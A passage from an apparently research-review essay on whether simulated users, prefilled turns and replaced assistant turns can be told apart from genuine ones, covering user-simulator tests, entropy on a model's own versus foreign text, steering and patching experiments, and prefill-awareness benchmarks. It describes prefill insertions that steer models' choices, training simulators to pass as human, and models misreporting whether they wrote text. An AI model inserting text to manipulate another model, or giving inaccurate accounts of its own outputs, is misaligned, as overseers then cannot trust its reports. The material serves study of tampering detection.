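A discriminator trained on the prompted simulator learned its obvious signs and missed nearly all the conversations from the fine-tuned one, much as boundary detectors fail on unfamiliar generators. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator detected both, so the subtler traces it learned seem to be present in the prompted simulator's text as well. The 99% result is therefore good evidence that these three simulators differ from people, but the same discriminator might not recognise a fourth.

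It also had a whole simulated conversation to work with, which no detector has just after a handoff.

### Reaction to what the assistant said

The simulated users in the planning conversations praised the assistant so uniformly that they were barely reacting to its answers. They gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of cases and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%. Among people, the figures were 25% and 13.6%, and most gave no feedback at all.

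The bad recommender in *ConvApparel* allows a better test, because a realistic simulated shopper should respond to it differently than to the helpful one. Human shoppers reported more frustration and less satisfaction with it. Meshi and colleagues gave two simulators, one using retrieved examples and one fine-tuned, data only from the helpful recommender, then had them shop with the bad one. Both adapted much as people had, with more frustration, more requests for clarification and fewer accepted recommendations. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically. A language model scored the frustration. In a separate check, its scores agreed only weakly with shoppers' own reports, but human observers did no better. So a simulator can react roughly as people do even when a discriminator recognises it almost every time.

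#### The same conversation, continued twice

Huang compared real and simulated users' replies to the same assistant messages, which either challenged or endorsed the user's position. The main simulator was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled each reply without being shown its source. It counted a reply as *pushback* if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their original position.

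The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements after which both the real and the simulated user replied. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna, the simulated user, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

Huang turns this into a single number. The effect of the assistant's stance on a source is

Δ = P(pushback after a challenge) − P(pushback after an endorsement)

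and the *stance gap* is D = Δ(simulated) − Δ(real). For real users Δ is about 0.12, and for Luna it is zero, so D is −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.08. A simulator that is simply more argumentative by a fixed amount has a stance gap of zero, because the extra pushback cancels out. D therefore measures whether the simulator changes its behaviour when it should, separately from how often it pushes back overall.

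Other simulators had smaller gaps:

| Simulator | Simulated pushback after challenge / endorsement | Real pushback in the same conversations | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% / 27.1% | 20.5% / 8.2% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% / 25.6% | 19.7% / 7.9% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% / 33.0% | 21.4% / 9.4% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% / 23.6% | 21.2% / 9.4% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% / 7.1% | 21.2% / 9.4% | −0.05 |

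Sol, Sonnet and Opus were close to real users only in the difference between the two rates. Opus pushed back after challenges about twice as often as real users did, and Sonnet did so even more often. The Claude results come from only 200 conversations, and Haiku's are too uncertain to distinguish it from either Luna or real users.

#### Why Luna's two rates are equal

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Huang had a model judge the position that the assistant took in each conversation, and divided the results accordingly:

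| Assistant's message | Judged correct? | Real users' pushback | Luna's pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Yes | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | No | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement | Yes | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | No | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Although the overall rates were equal, Luna pushed back slightly more after challenges when the assistant was right, and more after endorsements when it was wrong.

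When a user endorses a wrong position, the user was already wrong earlier in the conversation. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the crossing takes forever. The assistant agreed about what the observer sees, and the real user repeated the argument. Luna, writing as that user, objected that the infinite time is an artefact of the coordinate system, which refutes the user's own argument. A reader who saw only Luna's message might take it for a knowledgeable person's, and would need the earlier turns to notice anything odd.

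Huang suggests a "curse of knowledge", in which the simulator checks facts like an expert instead of defending a position like a user. The evidence for this is mixed. When Huang prompted Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, Luna disputed 41.3% of endorsements of wrong positions, down from 56.6%, but it still disputed about half of the wrong challenges. If excess knowledge were the whole explanation, both figures should have fallen. Because the prompt explicitly told Luna to react to agreement, part of the improvement may just come from following that instruction.

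Examples of real users' messages didn't restore the effect of stance either. Huang showed Luna three real replies to assistants that had taken the same stance or, for comparison, three real replies chosen at random. Both sets brought Luna's overall pushback closer to the human level, but neither made the pushback depend much on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user.

#### How firm the result is

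The size of the stance gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request, typically with "I meant ...", compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang had Claude read 40 of these messages from Luna, and about half insisted on the original request in other words. Counting that share as pushback shrinks D to between −0.08 and −0.05. Counting all such claims as pushback raises D to +0.03, with an interval that includes zero, so the gap disappears. Luna's sensitivity to correctness holds under either definition and is the more robust finding.

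Language models produced all of these labels. D was also negative with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge on a sample of 100 conversations, but it was +0.02 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge on a sample of the same size. The assistant's stance was not randomly assigned, so conversations with challenges may differ from those with endorsements in other ways.

A single reaction is weak evidence of where a handoff occurred. If a turn is otherwise equally likely to come from a person or from Luna, pushback after an endorsement makes Luna about 3.3 times as likely as a person to have written it, and pushback after a challenge only 1.3 times. Two independent cases of pushback after an endorsement would raise the ratio to about 11. But assistants fairly rarely take a clear stance on a user's position, so a short conversation may not contain such a stance.

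### TRACER: training on the course of a conversation

A developer can train a simulator on how conversations develop as well as on individual messages. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with real customer-service chats in which businesses try to get a customer's contact details. A chat counts as a *conversion* if the customer provides them.

Before each reply, TRACER writes a short rationale and an intent score from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means the customer has left, 1 means they have refused, and 5 means they have given contact details. The real customers never recorded scores, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet inferred them from the transcripts.

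Training has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on 6,312 real sessions, which teaches the model to reproduce the customers' messages along with the inferred rationales and scores. In the second, the model plays the customer in complete conversations with a fixed assistant, eight times for each of 1,728 other sessions. *Reinforcement learning* then makes the choices that led to high-reward conversations more likely. The reward is

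R = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × final intent + 0.3 × path

The format term checks that the output has the required parts. The final-intent term is 1 if the last intent score matches the real customer's and 0 if it doesn't. The path term compares the two series of scores with *dynamic time warping*, which lines them up in order but lets either one move faster. If C is the total difference between the aligned scores, and the real and simulated conversations have T and T′ user turns, then

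path = exp(−(C + |T′ − T|)/T)

Suppose the real customer's scores were 2, 3, 3, 5 and the simulated customer's were 2, 3, 5. The two series align perfectly, so C is 0 and the only penalty is for the missing turn. The path term is exp(−1/4), or about 0.78, and the whole reward is 0.93. If the simulated customer's scores were instead 2, 2, 2, they would miss the final score and C would be 5. The path term would be exp(−6/4), or 0.22, which the method multiplies by 0.2 because the series never changes. The whole reward would be about 0.21, nearly all of it for correct formatting.

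The training also adjusts the credit for individual turns. Turns followed by large departures from the real path receive less credit if the conversation did better than the average of the other seven attempts, and more of the blame if it did worse.

#### The test with human judges

Chen and colleagues sampled 500 sessions. For each, a trained annotator read two conversations with the same customer profile, one with the real customer and one with a simulated customer, and judged which customer was human. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

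The judges were right more than 98% of the time against general-purpose models, 61.8% of the time against a version of TRACER that had only the first stage of training, and 49.5% of the time against the full 7-billion-parameter model, TRACER-7B.

The judges' reasons fit the differences in wording and behaviour found elsewhere. They marked 96.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's conversations as lacking human imperfections, such as typos and fillers, and 87.2% as giving too much information at once. For TRACER-7B, the figures were 3.0% and 0.8%. Excessive cooperation was harder to remove, and the judges still noted it in 27.2% of TRACER-7B's conversations.

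### What near-chance accuracy proves

The 49.5% result shows that these judges, reading one pair at a time, could not reliably pick out the person. With 500 judgements, chance alone could move the figure by about four percentage points either way, so any real advantage was probably small. The judges struggled even though they had about a year's experience in labelling data and a written guide to the signs of human and generated text, which warned them that a model may add typos on purpose.

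Another method could still do better than the human judges. Simulated customers from the partly trained version of TRACER gave their contact details in only 12.2% of sessions, while real customers did so in 51.2%. Suppose a judge ignored the wording, picked whichever customer had given contact details as the real one, and tossed a coin if both or neither had. At those rates, the judge would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the annotators.

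The annotators had little reason to try this rule, because customers often keep their phone numbers private. The problem shows up only across many conversations. Some general-purpose models had conversion rates that were too low and others had rates that were too high, ranging from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

The same rule would be useless against the full TRACER-7B, whose conversion rate was 50.5%. But when Chen and colleagues sorted the test sessions into groups of similar customers of the same business, the simulated conversion rate within a group differed from the real one by 16.5 percentage points on average. A group has only about five sessions, so some of that difference is noise. Even so, a simulator can have the right average while its individual customers make the wrong decisions.

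A trained classifier might also succeed where the annotators failed. In *ConvApparel*, the discriminator easily recognised a simulator fine-tuned on real shoppers' messages, which is roughly what the first stage of TRACER's training produces. But the two projects differ in subject and underlying models. Chen and colleagues didn't train a classifier to recognise TRACER, and Meshi and colleagues didn't ask human judges to identify their simulators, so it remains unknown how much better a classifier could do than people on the same simulator.

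TRACER's training may have strengthened at least one trace of machine authorship. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of its output fell steadily, so its word choices became more predictable to the model itself. The reward doesn't penalise this, and a human reader would struggle to notice it, but a detector that measures surprise might detect it.

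## How a model's predictions change when the text is not its own

Surprise and entropy come from a model's own predictions, so a model produces them whenever it reads a conversation, even when nobody is using it as a detector. G. and Lindsey measured both and found that chatbots are usually more certain about the next token when they wrote the text so far than when another model did.

The effect appears after *post-training*, which turns a *base model*, trained only to predict existing text, into a chatbot. A base model's predictions during training never affect what it reads next, but each word a chatbot writes becomes part of its input. G. and Lindsey argue that a chatbot can therefore benefit from distinguishing its own output from other text. They describe the change as a move from simulating a character to acting as one, though their measurements don't depend on that interpretation.

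### Models reading one another's answers

The largest contrast comes from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Its median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of H nats is the uncertainty of choosing among e^H equally likely tokens, so these medians correspond to about 1.02 and 5.7 tokens. But chat answers and web pages differ in genre as well as source, and the web pages had no chat template around them.

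Chatbots also generally write with low entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of options per token and found that post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. This generally low entropy probably explains some of the gap between chat and web text.

Another comparison confounds role with source. G. and Lindsey had a small Qwen model play the user in conversations with each of five chatbots. All five had lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's, but Qwen wrote every user turn and each chatbot wrote its own assistant turns.

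A more controlled test varied which model wrote the text separately from how the text was presented. Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. Llama was then given all the answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and as plain text without a template. In every format, the entropy of its predictions was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. For the base version of Llama, entropy was nearly the same whichever model had written the answers.

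When all five models read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own. This also held when every model wrote and read as a pirate, or as a scientist. If Llama's answers had simply been the easiest to predict, the other models should also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The persona still made some difference. When Llama wrote text under eight personas and read each text under all eight, its entropy was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant. A change of persona can therefore look a little like a change of source, even though the same model wrote everything.

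### Size and training

The effect depends on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. In larger models, entropy was lower on their own text, and the gap grew with size to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. The abstract of *From Simulation to Enaction* describes on-policy entropy as three to four times lower "across model families and size classes", which can't be true of this comparison at the smallest size.

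OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, makes it possible to follow the effect through training. Its post-training starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. DPO comes next, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. G. and Lindsey compared the 32-billion-parameter version's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on the other models' answers:

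| Checkpoint | As the assistant's turn | As the user's turn or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After DPO | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the larger increase in the gap |

After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage existed only behind the marker for the assistant's role. DPO extended it to the other formats.

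This is surprising because neither of those stages requires the model to train on its own text. In 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, also names Qwen3-32B as the source of the chosen responses for the reasoning version. So training on preferences between two other models' responses may be enough to spread the effect beyond the assistant's turn.

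G. and Lindsey suggest that the model's confidence builds on itself. Training on assistant turns makes the model more confident in predicting those turns, so its own answers contain fewer surprising tokens. Base models already tend to become more confident when text contains fewer surprises, so the model's confidence rises further.

Unlike in the five-model comparison, the text in the checkpoint results changed along with the model, because each checkpoint read answers it had written itself. If DPO and reinforcement learning made OLMo-3's answers more formulaic, any model might predict them more easily. Having other models read each checkpoint's answers would help to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

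### From surprise to entropy

The cascade relies on a link between how surprising the last token was and how uncertain the model is about the next one. Some of the evidence comes from varying the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often when it is raised. As the base version of Llama continued web texts, its entropy fell at low temperatures, stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1 (which leaves the probabilities unchanged), and rose at a high temperature.

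For a more direct test, G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed and changed only the next token. They recorded the model's entropy H, added one of 20 tokens ranging from very likely to unlikely, and recorded the new entropy H′. If S is the surprise of the added token, the results roughly follow a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right is the *relative excess surprise*, which is zero when a token is exactly as surprising as the model expected. The slope a measures how strongly excess surprise changes the entropy. The constant β is the relative change in entropy when there is no excess surprise.

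The slope was similar for the chatbot answering questions, the same chatbot reading web text, and the base model reading web text. The constant was strongly negative in chat and near zero in the other two. So in chat, entropy tends to fall even after a token that is at least as surprising as expected.

Take the basil reply that has reached "too much", where H is 0.80 nats, and suppose for illustration that a is 0.2. The table compares an invented chat value of −0.3 for β with a value of zero:

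| Next word | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | New entropy if β = −0.3 | New entropy if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.36 | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| sun | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| salt | 2.30 | 1.87 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

For "salt" in chat, the relative change is 0.2 × 1.87 − 0.3 ≈ 0.07, so the entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

If the model draws the word itself, the excess surprise averages zero, and the expected new entropy in chat is 0.56 nats. The expected new entropy is 0.70 nats if the word is chosen by the person in the earlier example who favours "salt". The proposed mechanism would therefore leave the model less certain after that person's text than after its own.

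But someone who always writes "water" would lower the entropy to 0.47, below the average for the model's own choices. Low entropy therefore indicates predictable text, which the model may not have written.

The negative constant may also partly reflect the fact that all the chat measurements come from the start of an answer, where one token can settle a lot about what follows. The formula shouldn't be applied repeatedly as if every later token had the same effect.

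#### Changing the model's internal surprise

To test whether surprise causes the change in entropy, G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group. They then pushed the activations in the model's first 40 layers towards one of these averages, a technique called *steering*. Pushing towards the high-surprise averages raised the output entropy, and pushing towards the low-surprise averages lowered it.

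The model also has an internal record of its own entropy, but steering along that record had little effect. Across averages from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output changed by only 0.04 nats in chat. So the surprise record affects the model's certainty much more than the entropy record does. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show how much of the gap between a model's own text and other text the mechanism explains.

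Findings by Yang and colleagues fit part of this account. Inserting unexpected text made models less certain again, while a short opening in a typical chatbot style made base models more certain. Another chatbot's stock phrases might therefore lower a model's entropy and hide some of the difference between sources.

#### Replaced turns and the time after a change

In one test of internal activations, Llama processed multi-turn chats in which the assistant's turns were either its own or replacements from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a setup close to a conversation with mixed sources. The activation directions that tracked surprise and entropy in one case were nearly perpendicular to those in the other, even though the model and chat format were the same. The comparison does not completely isolate authorship, because answers from a much smaller model probably differ in quality as well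 as style.

A follow-up experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) suggests how quickly a model adjusts to a new voice. Llama answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then processed each answer twice, once with the original role instructions and once with instructions to be a helpful assistant. Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high with the assistant instructions as with the role instructions, but the difference had narrowed by token 80.

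If the same holds for a change of source, surprise would be most informative just after the handoff, when a classifier that needs a lot of text is least reliable. But in this experiment one model wrote all the text, in three exaggerated styles.

### When a prefill conflicts with the plan

The haggis example, in which a model's own words become off-policy after a different request, is one of eight pairs of prompts, each with an open request such as "Think of a food" and a specific one such as "Describe haggis". For each pair, G. and Lindsey took the first few words of the model's answer to the specific request and used them as a prefill after both requests. The prefill was the same after both, so writing style could not explain any difference.

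The first test was whether the model had a preferred topic. Across 50 answers to each open-ended request, post-trained Llama mentioned fewer topics than the base model and chose its most common topic more often. The post-trained model behaves as if it has largely settled on a topic before writing the first word.

In every domain, the post-trained model's text after the prefill had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed the matching specific one. The base model's text had lower entropy after the open request. G. and Lindsey conclude that the prefill conflicts with a topic the post-trained model has already chosen, but narrows the options for the base model, which hasn't chosen one.

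A simpler explanation is that "Describe haggis" gives more guidance on what to write than "Think of a food". The base model had the same guidance but showed the opposite pattern. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because post-training also makes a model follow requests more closely.

### Explicit reports use a different route

Higher entropy in foreign text does not mean that a model can report the change. G. and Lindsey therefore told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to answer a question and then give a verdict. (How well newer models do at such tasks is a separate question, which Wang and colleagues tested more widely.)

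The team wanted to know what information the verdict depends on. As a model reads, it stores *keys and values* for each token, which later tokens use to retrieve information about the earlier text. In *patching*, the experimenter replaces some of these stored numbers with those from another run. The text of the conversation stays the same, but later tokens retrieve different information about it.

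In one version, Llama freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill. The team then replaced the stored numbers for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The user's message still asked for any food, but its stored numbers now represented a request about haggis, which did not match Llama's answer. Llama then falsely reported a prefill. This worked in all eight domains, although the team had to try different moments for the replacement. Replacing the numbers from the first generated token worked in only five domains.

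The reverse patch hid a real prefill. Llama received an open request and an answer beginning "Haggis is", a prefill it normally detected. The patch replaced the stored numbers with those from "Describe haggis", so the request and the answer matched again. The team tested this patch in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before patching, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four domains.

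Patching still worked when the team applied it after Llama had finished its answer, just before the model began to analyse it. By then, the model had already processed the answer, so the replacement could not change the surprise or entropy at those tokens. The verdict therefore seems to depend on a comparison that the model makes only when it has to report.

Llama could still have used its internal record of surprise to make that late comparison. To check, the team split the patch's effect into the part within the directions that track surprise and entropy and the part outside them. The part within those directions left the verdict unchanged, and the part outside reproduced the whole effect. So in this task, the information that changes the verdict does not pass through the surprise and entropy directions the team had identified.

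An experiment with Claude Opus 4.1 also points to a stored intention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally apologised and said the word was an accident. When Lindsey added an internal representation of the word's meaning before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word. Adding the representation only after the inserted word did not have this effect. This is consistent with Llama's late patches, which changed the stored form of the user's message, because that message also came before the answer.

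### A direction for "self"

Earlier research also found that explicit judgements of authorship do not simply follow surprise. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed an 8-billion-parameter chatbot one text at a time and asked whether it was the author. It correctly distinguished its own texts from human ones 57% to 66% of the time on three datasets and 52% on a fourth, which was not clearly better than guessing. The base model scored about 50% on all four.

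In the pairs of texts shown to the chatbot, its own text usually had lower *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average surprise. Always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have done better than the chatbot in most comparisons. The chatbot's answers were almost unrelated to perplexity, with correlations of at most 0.16.

The researchers then looked for what the chatbot used instead. They took 290 pairs that it had judged correctly, each containing one of its own texts and one human text. They subtracted its average activations for the human texts from its average activations for its own texts, and removed components related to the wording of the answer options. This left a direction in the chatbot's activations, which they associate with a concept of "self".

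Adding this direction at layers 14 to 16 could make the chatbot claim it had written every text, and subtracting it could make the chatbot deny writing any of them. When the researchers removed the direction, the chatbot claimed less than 30% of the texts, down from about half. The direction also worked when they applied it only to the text being judged and not to the answer. They could also change which of two texts the chatbot chose as its own.

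The direction may represent the style of a helpful assistant more than that of one particular author. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, while unpleasant or technical texts produced activations in the opposite direction. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, the chatbot could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, but it largely lost the ability to distinguish them from other chatbots' texts.

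G. and Lindsey suggest that separate routes could explain why surprise affects which answers a model prefers as a judge but not what it reports about authorship. Results in the follow-up paper suggest that these routes are less separate than that. G. showed the 70-billion-parameter Llama short summaries and steered it along a direction related to entropy. Strong steering one way made the model claim it had written nearly every summary, including human ones, and strong steering the other way made it deny writing nearly every one.

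Most of that effect came from the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary's tokens never made the model label human text as its own, and steering in either direction made it less likely to label its own text correctly. The patching result therefore shows that the model has a separate way to detect a prefill that changes the topic, but entropy-related signals can still influence its other judgements of authorship.

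### "Not mine" does not mean "human-written"

In the controlled entropy tests, models read text by other models. The web pages were mostly human-written, but they also differed from the chat answers in genre and format. The results therefore can't show whether a model's predictions differ between human text and text by other models. A model's entropy could be higher after both a person's message and another chatbot's because the model would not have written either.

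Human text differs measurably from a model's own. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared one- or two-sentence news summaries written by people with summaries written by the model under test. They measured detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model was given the prompt with the original article, but only 0.48 when it was given the summary alone. A detector that relies on perplexity may therefore need the earlier turns of a conversation to judge a reply.

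A simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.99 at telling the model's own summaries from human ones, even without the prompt. The activations therefore contained this information, but the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so its success does not show that the model uses the information. The comparison included no summaries by other models, which the classifier might have labelled as human, as the model's own, or as a mix of the two.

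In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B text from three sources, which were the model itself, humans and ChatGPT. When the model only read the texts, its activations formed three fairly distinct groups. When it was asked about authorship, its own texts stood out more clearly, but the human and ChatGPT texts became harder to tell apart. This suggests that the model was separating its own text from all other text, although the evidence that the other two groups blurred together is a visual map of the activations. The model's answers were poor, with 46% accuracy when the other texts were human and 33% when they were ChatGPT's.

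A model can fail to identify text it wrote. G. found that Llama gave an average probability of about 0.05 to having written its own summaries in a pirate's voice, compared with 0.89 for those in a librarian's. It also classified famous passages, such as Shakespeare's, as not its own, although its entropy on them was very low because it had memorised them. A user who pastes a well-known speech into a chat could thus lower the model's entropy without the model classifying the speech as its own.

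G. and Lindsey say they do not know how the effect behaves when a model's own text alternates closely with text from elsewhere, such as documents and the output of other programs. Ordinary chats also alternate in this way, because each reply follows a message the model did not write.

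## Whether a model can say which turns were replaced

A chatbot's predictions tend to have higher entropy on other models' text than on its own. But the patching experiment showed that Llama's explicit verdict on a prefill came through a different internal pathway, so such verdicts have to be tested separately. The most detailed test is in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, where Wang and colleagues kept or replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations and asked 14 models about it.

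### One turn, kept or replaced

Each conversation comes in 14 versions, which makes 2,772 test items. Two versions keep the chosen turn. Six replace it with text from another model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude 3.5 Haiku). Of the other six, one uses GPT-4o-mini with a different persona, one paraphrases GPT-4o-mini's text, three have one model imitate another's style, and one pastes in a passage from an unrelated dataset.

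The tested model reads the whole conversation and performs one of five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to produce | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the turn has a different source from the other assistant turns | AUROC |
| Forced choice | "Same" or "different" | Accuracy |
| Attribution | Same source, another dataset, another model, a human editor, or unsure | Accuracy |
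| Localization | The numbers of the sentences that look foreign | F1 |
| Continuation | The next assistant turn, with no hint that anything is wrong | How often it mentions tampering |

In one conversation, a user asks about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, and the assistant's turns are short and casual. The researchers replaced one of them with GPT-4o-mini's formal list of places to look, such as police reports and crime maps. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% probability that this turn came from a different source, citing the sudden change in style. GPT-4o-mini gave a 10% probability and called the turn consistent with the others.

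Results for ten of the models show how much they differ:

| Model | Probability task (AUROC) | Attribution | Localization (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 86.6% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 75.1% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 67.3% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 67.4% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 9.6% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 24.2% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 1.5% | 0.38 |
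| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 2.7% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 15.3% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 | 17.4% | 0.42 |

These figures exclude the passages from an unrelated dataset because they are too easy to spot. Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.80, which means it gave a replaced turn a higher probability than a kept one about four times in five.

A score below 0.5, such as GPT-4o-mini's, means that the model tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements. GPT-4o-mini's ratings still reflected some difference between the two, since reversing them would give a score of 0.64, nearly as good as GPT-5.2's. One possible reason is that the replacements read like ordinary chatbot answers, while the originals came from volunteers or from Anthropic's models of 2022. A preference for its own text is less likely, since it made little difference which of the six models had written the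 replacement. That was true for every tested model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a mismatch with the rest of the conversation and do not recognise particular writers.

#### Whose turns the "originals" are

The tested model did not write even the original turns, and the question compares the chosen turn only with the other assistant turns. A high score therefore means that a model can spot a change of source in a conversation it took no part in. This is a fairly direct test of finding a handoff in a chat, but a poor one of self-recognition.

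Wang and colleagues don't split their results by dataset, although the turns around a replacement are mostly human-written in OASST1 and model-generated in HH-RLHF. The overall 0.80 could therefore combine near-perfect detection in one dataset with weak detection in the other, so we can't tell from this test whether a change from human to model is easier to notice than a change between models.

The label "same source" is also imprecise, because in either dataset several people or models can write the assistant turns in a single conversation. So when a model marks a turn that was not replaced as coming from a different writer, it may be correct.

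### Naming the source and finding the sentences

Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% on attribution, where random guessing among the five answers would score 20%. A model that always answered "another model" would score 84.6% if that is the correct answer for every item with a replaced turn, since these make up 2,178 of the 2,574 scored items. The wording of the question also encourages that answer, because it is about the most likely source *if* the turn was a replacement. A model that always answered "same source" would score 15.4%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 15.3%. Much of the spread in this column may come from which answer each model tends to give.

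Localization has a different problem. *F1* combines precision P, the share of the chosen sentences that really are foreign, with recall R, the share of the foreign sentences that the model chose:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

In the published examples, every sentence of a replaced turn counts as foreign. The list about crime in Richmond has 13 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose only the last, a friendly offer of further help. Its precision was 1 and its recall 1/13, which gives an F1 of 0.14, whereas choosing all 13 sentences would have given an F1 of 1.

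A model that flags everything therefore gets a perfect score, while one that flags only the most telling sentence scores about the same as Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues interpret the best detectors' low localization scores as evidence that detection and localization are separate abilities. They also describe the three best localizers as no better than chance at detection, although their results give two of the three an AUROC of 0.60 or more. The localization scores may only reflect how each model understood the instruction. They also provide little evidence about whether models can find a handoff *inside* a turn, since each of these turns has a single source throughout.

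### Noticing a prefill and going along with it

Another experiment by the same group did use the tested model's own answers as the untouched text. The researchers asked eight models to choose between everyday options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring one option as half-finished reasoning, as the opening of the answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

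They measured whether the model, when asked afterwards, answered that some of its earlier text was not its own (*detection*), and whether its final choice differed from the inserted one (*resistance*).

When the inserted text argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type. It never denied writing an answer that had been left unchanged. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was only 0.08. With a complete inserted turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 28% of trials while still claiming the inserted turn as its own. With an inserted opening, it went along with the text in 28% of trials and then denied writing it.

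In the main version of the experiment, the tested model had itself written the inserted text after being told to argue for a given option, so these detection rates don't measure how often a model recognises text from another source. The text was off-policy only in the stricter sense that G. and Lindsey use.

To change the source of the insertions, the researchers had four other models rephrase them while keeping the same arguments. This multiplied the odds of disowning the text by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance in any model. The option that the text argued for affected resistance more than detection. Arguing against Opus 4.5's usual choice multiplied its odds of resisting by 32, but its odds of detecting the insertion by only 1.7.

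What the Claude models reported therefore depended mostly on whether the source of the text changed, while what they did depended mostly on whether the opinion changed. The effect of opinion is clearer in a further set of 331 questions about ethics and matters such as seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the time on these questions, compared with 49% on the everyday questions. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on inserted and on untouched text, fell from 67% to 53%, where 50% is guessing. It usually treated the inserted view as its own mistake and corrected it, so a model that rejects an inserted turn has not necessarily noticed the insertion.

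Some models seem to need a very large difference in style to notice replaced turns. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the insertions as pirate talk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 99.7% of them, but DeepSeek V3 disowned none. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of insertions in all capitals and 96% of those in "uwu", a kind of internet baby talk. Such extreme text may also draw a model into role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the others. But they show that a model can be at chance on ordinary differences and still notice big ones.

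### How the question changes the answer

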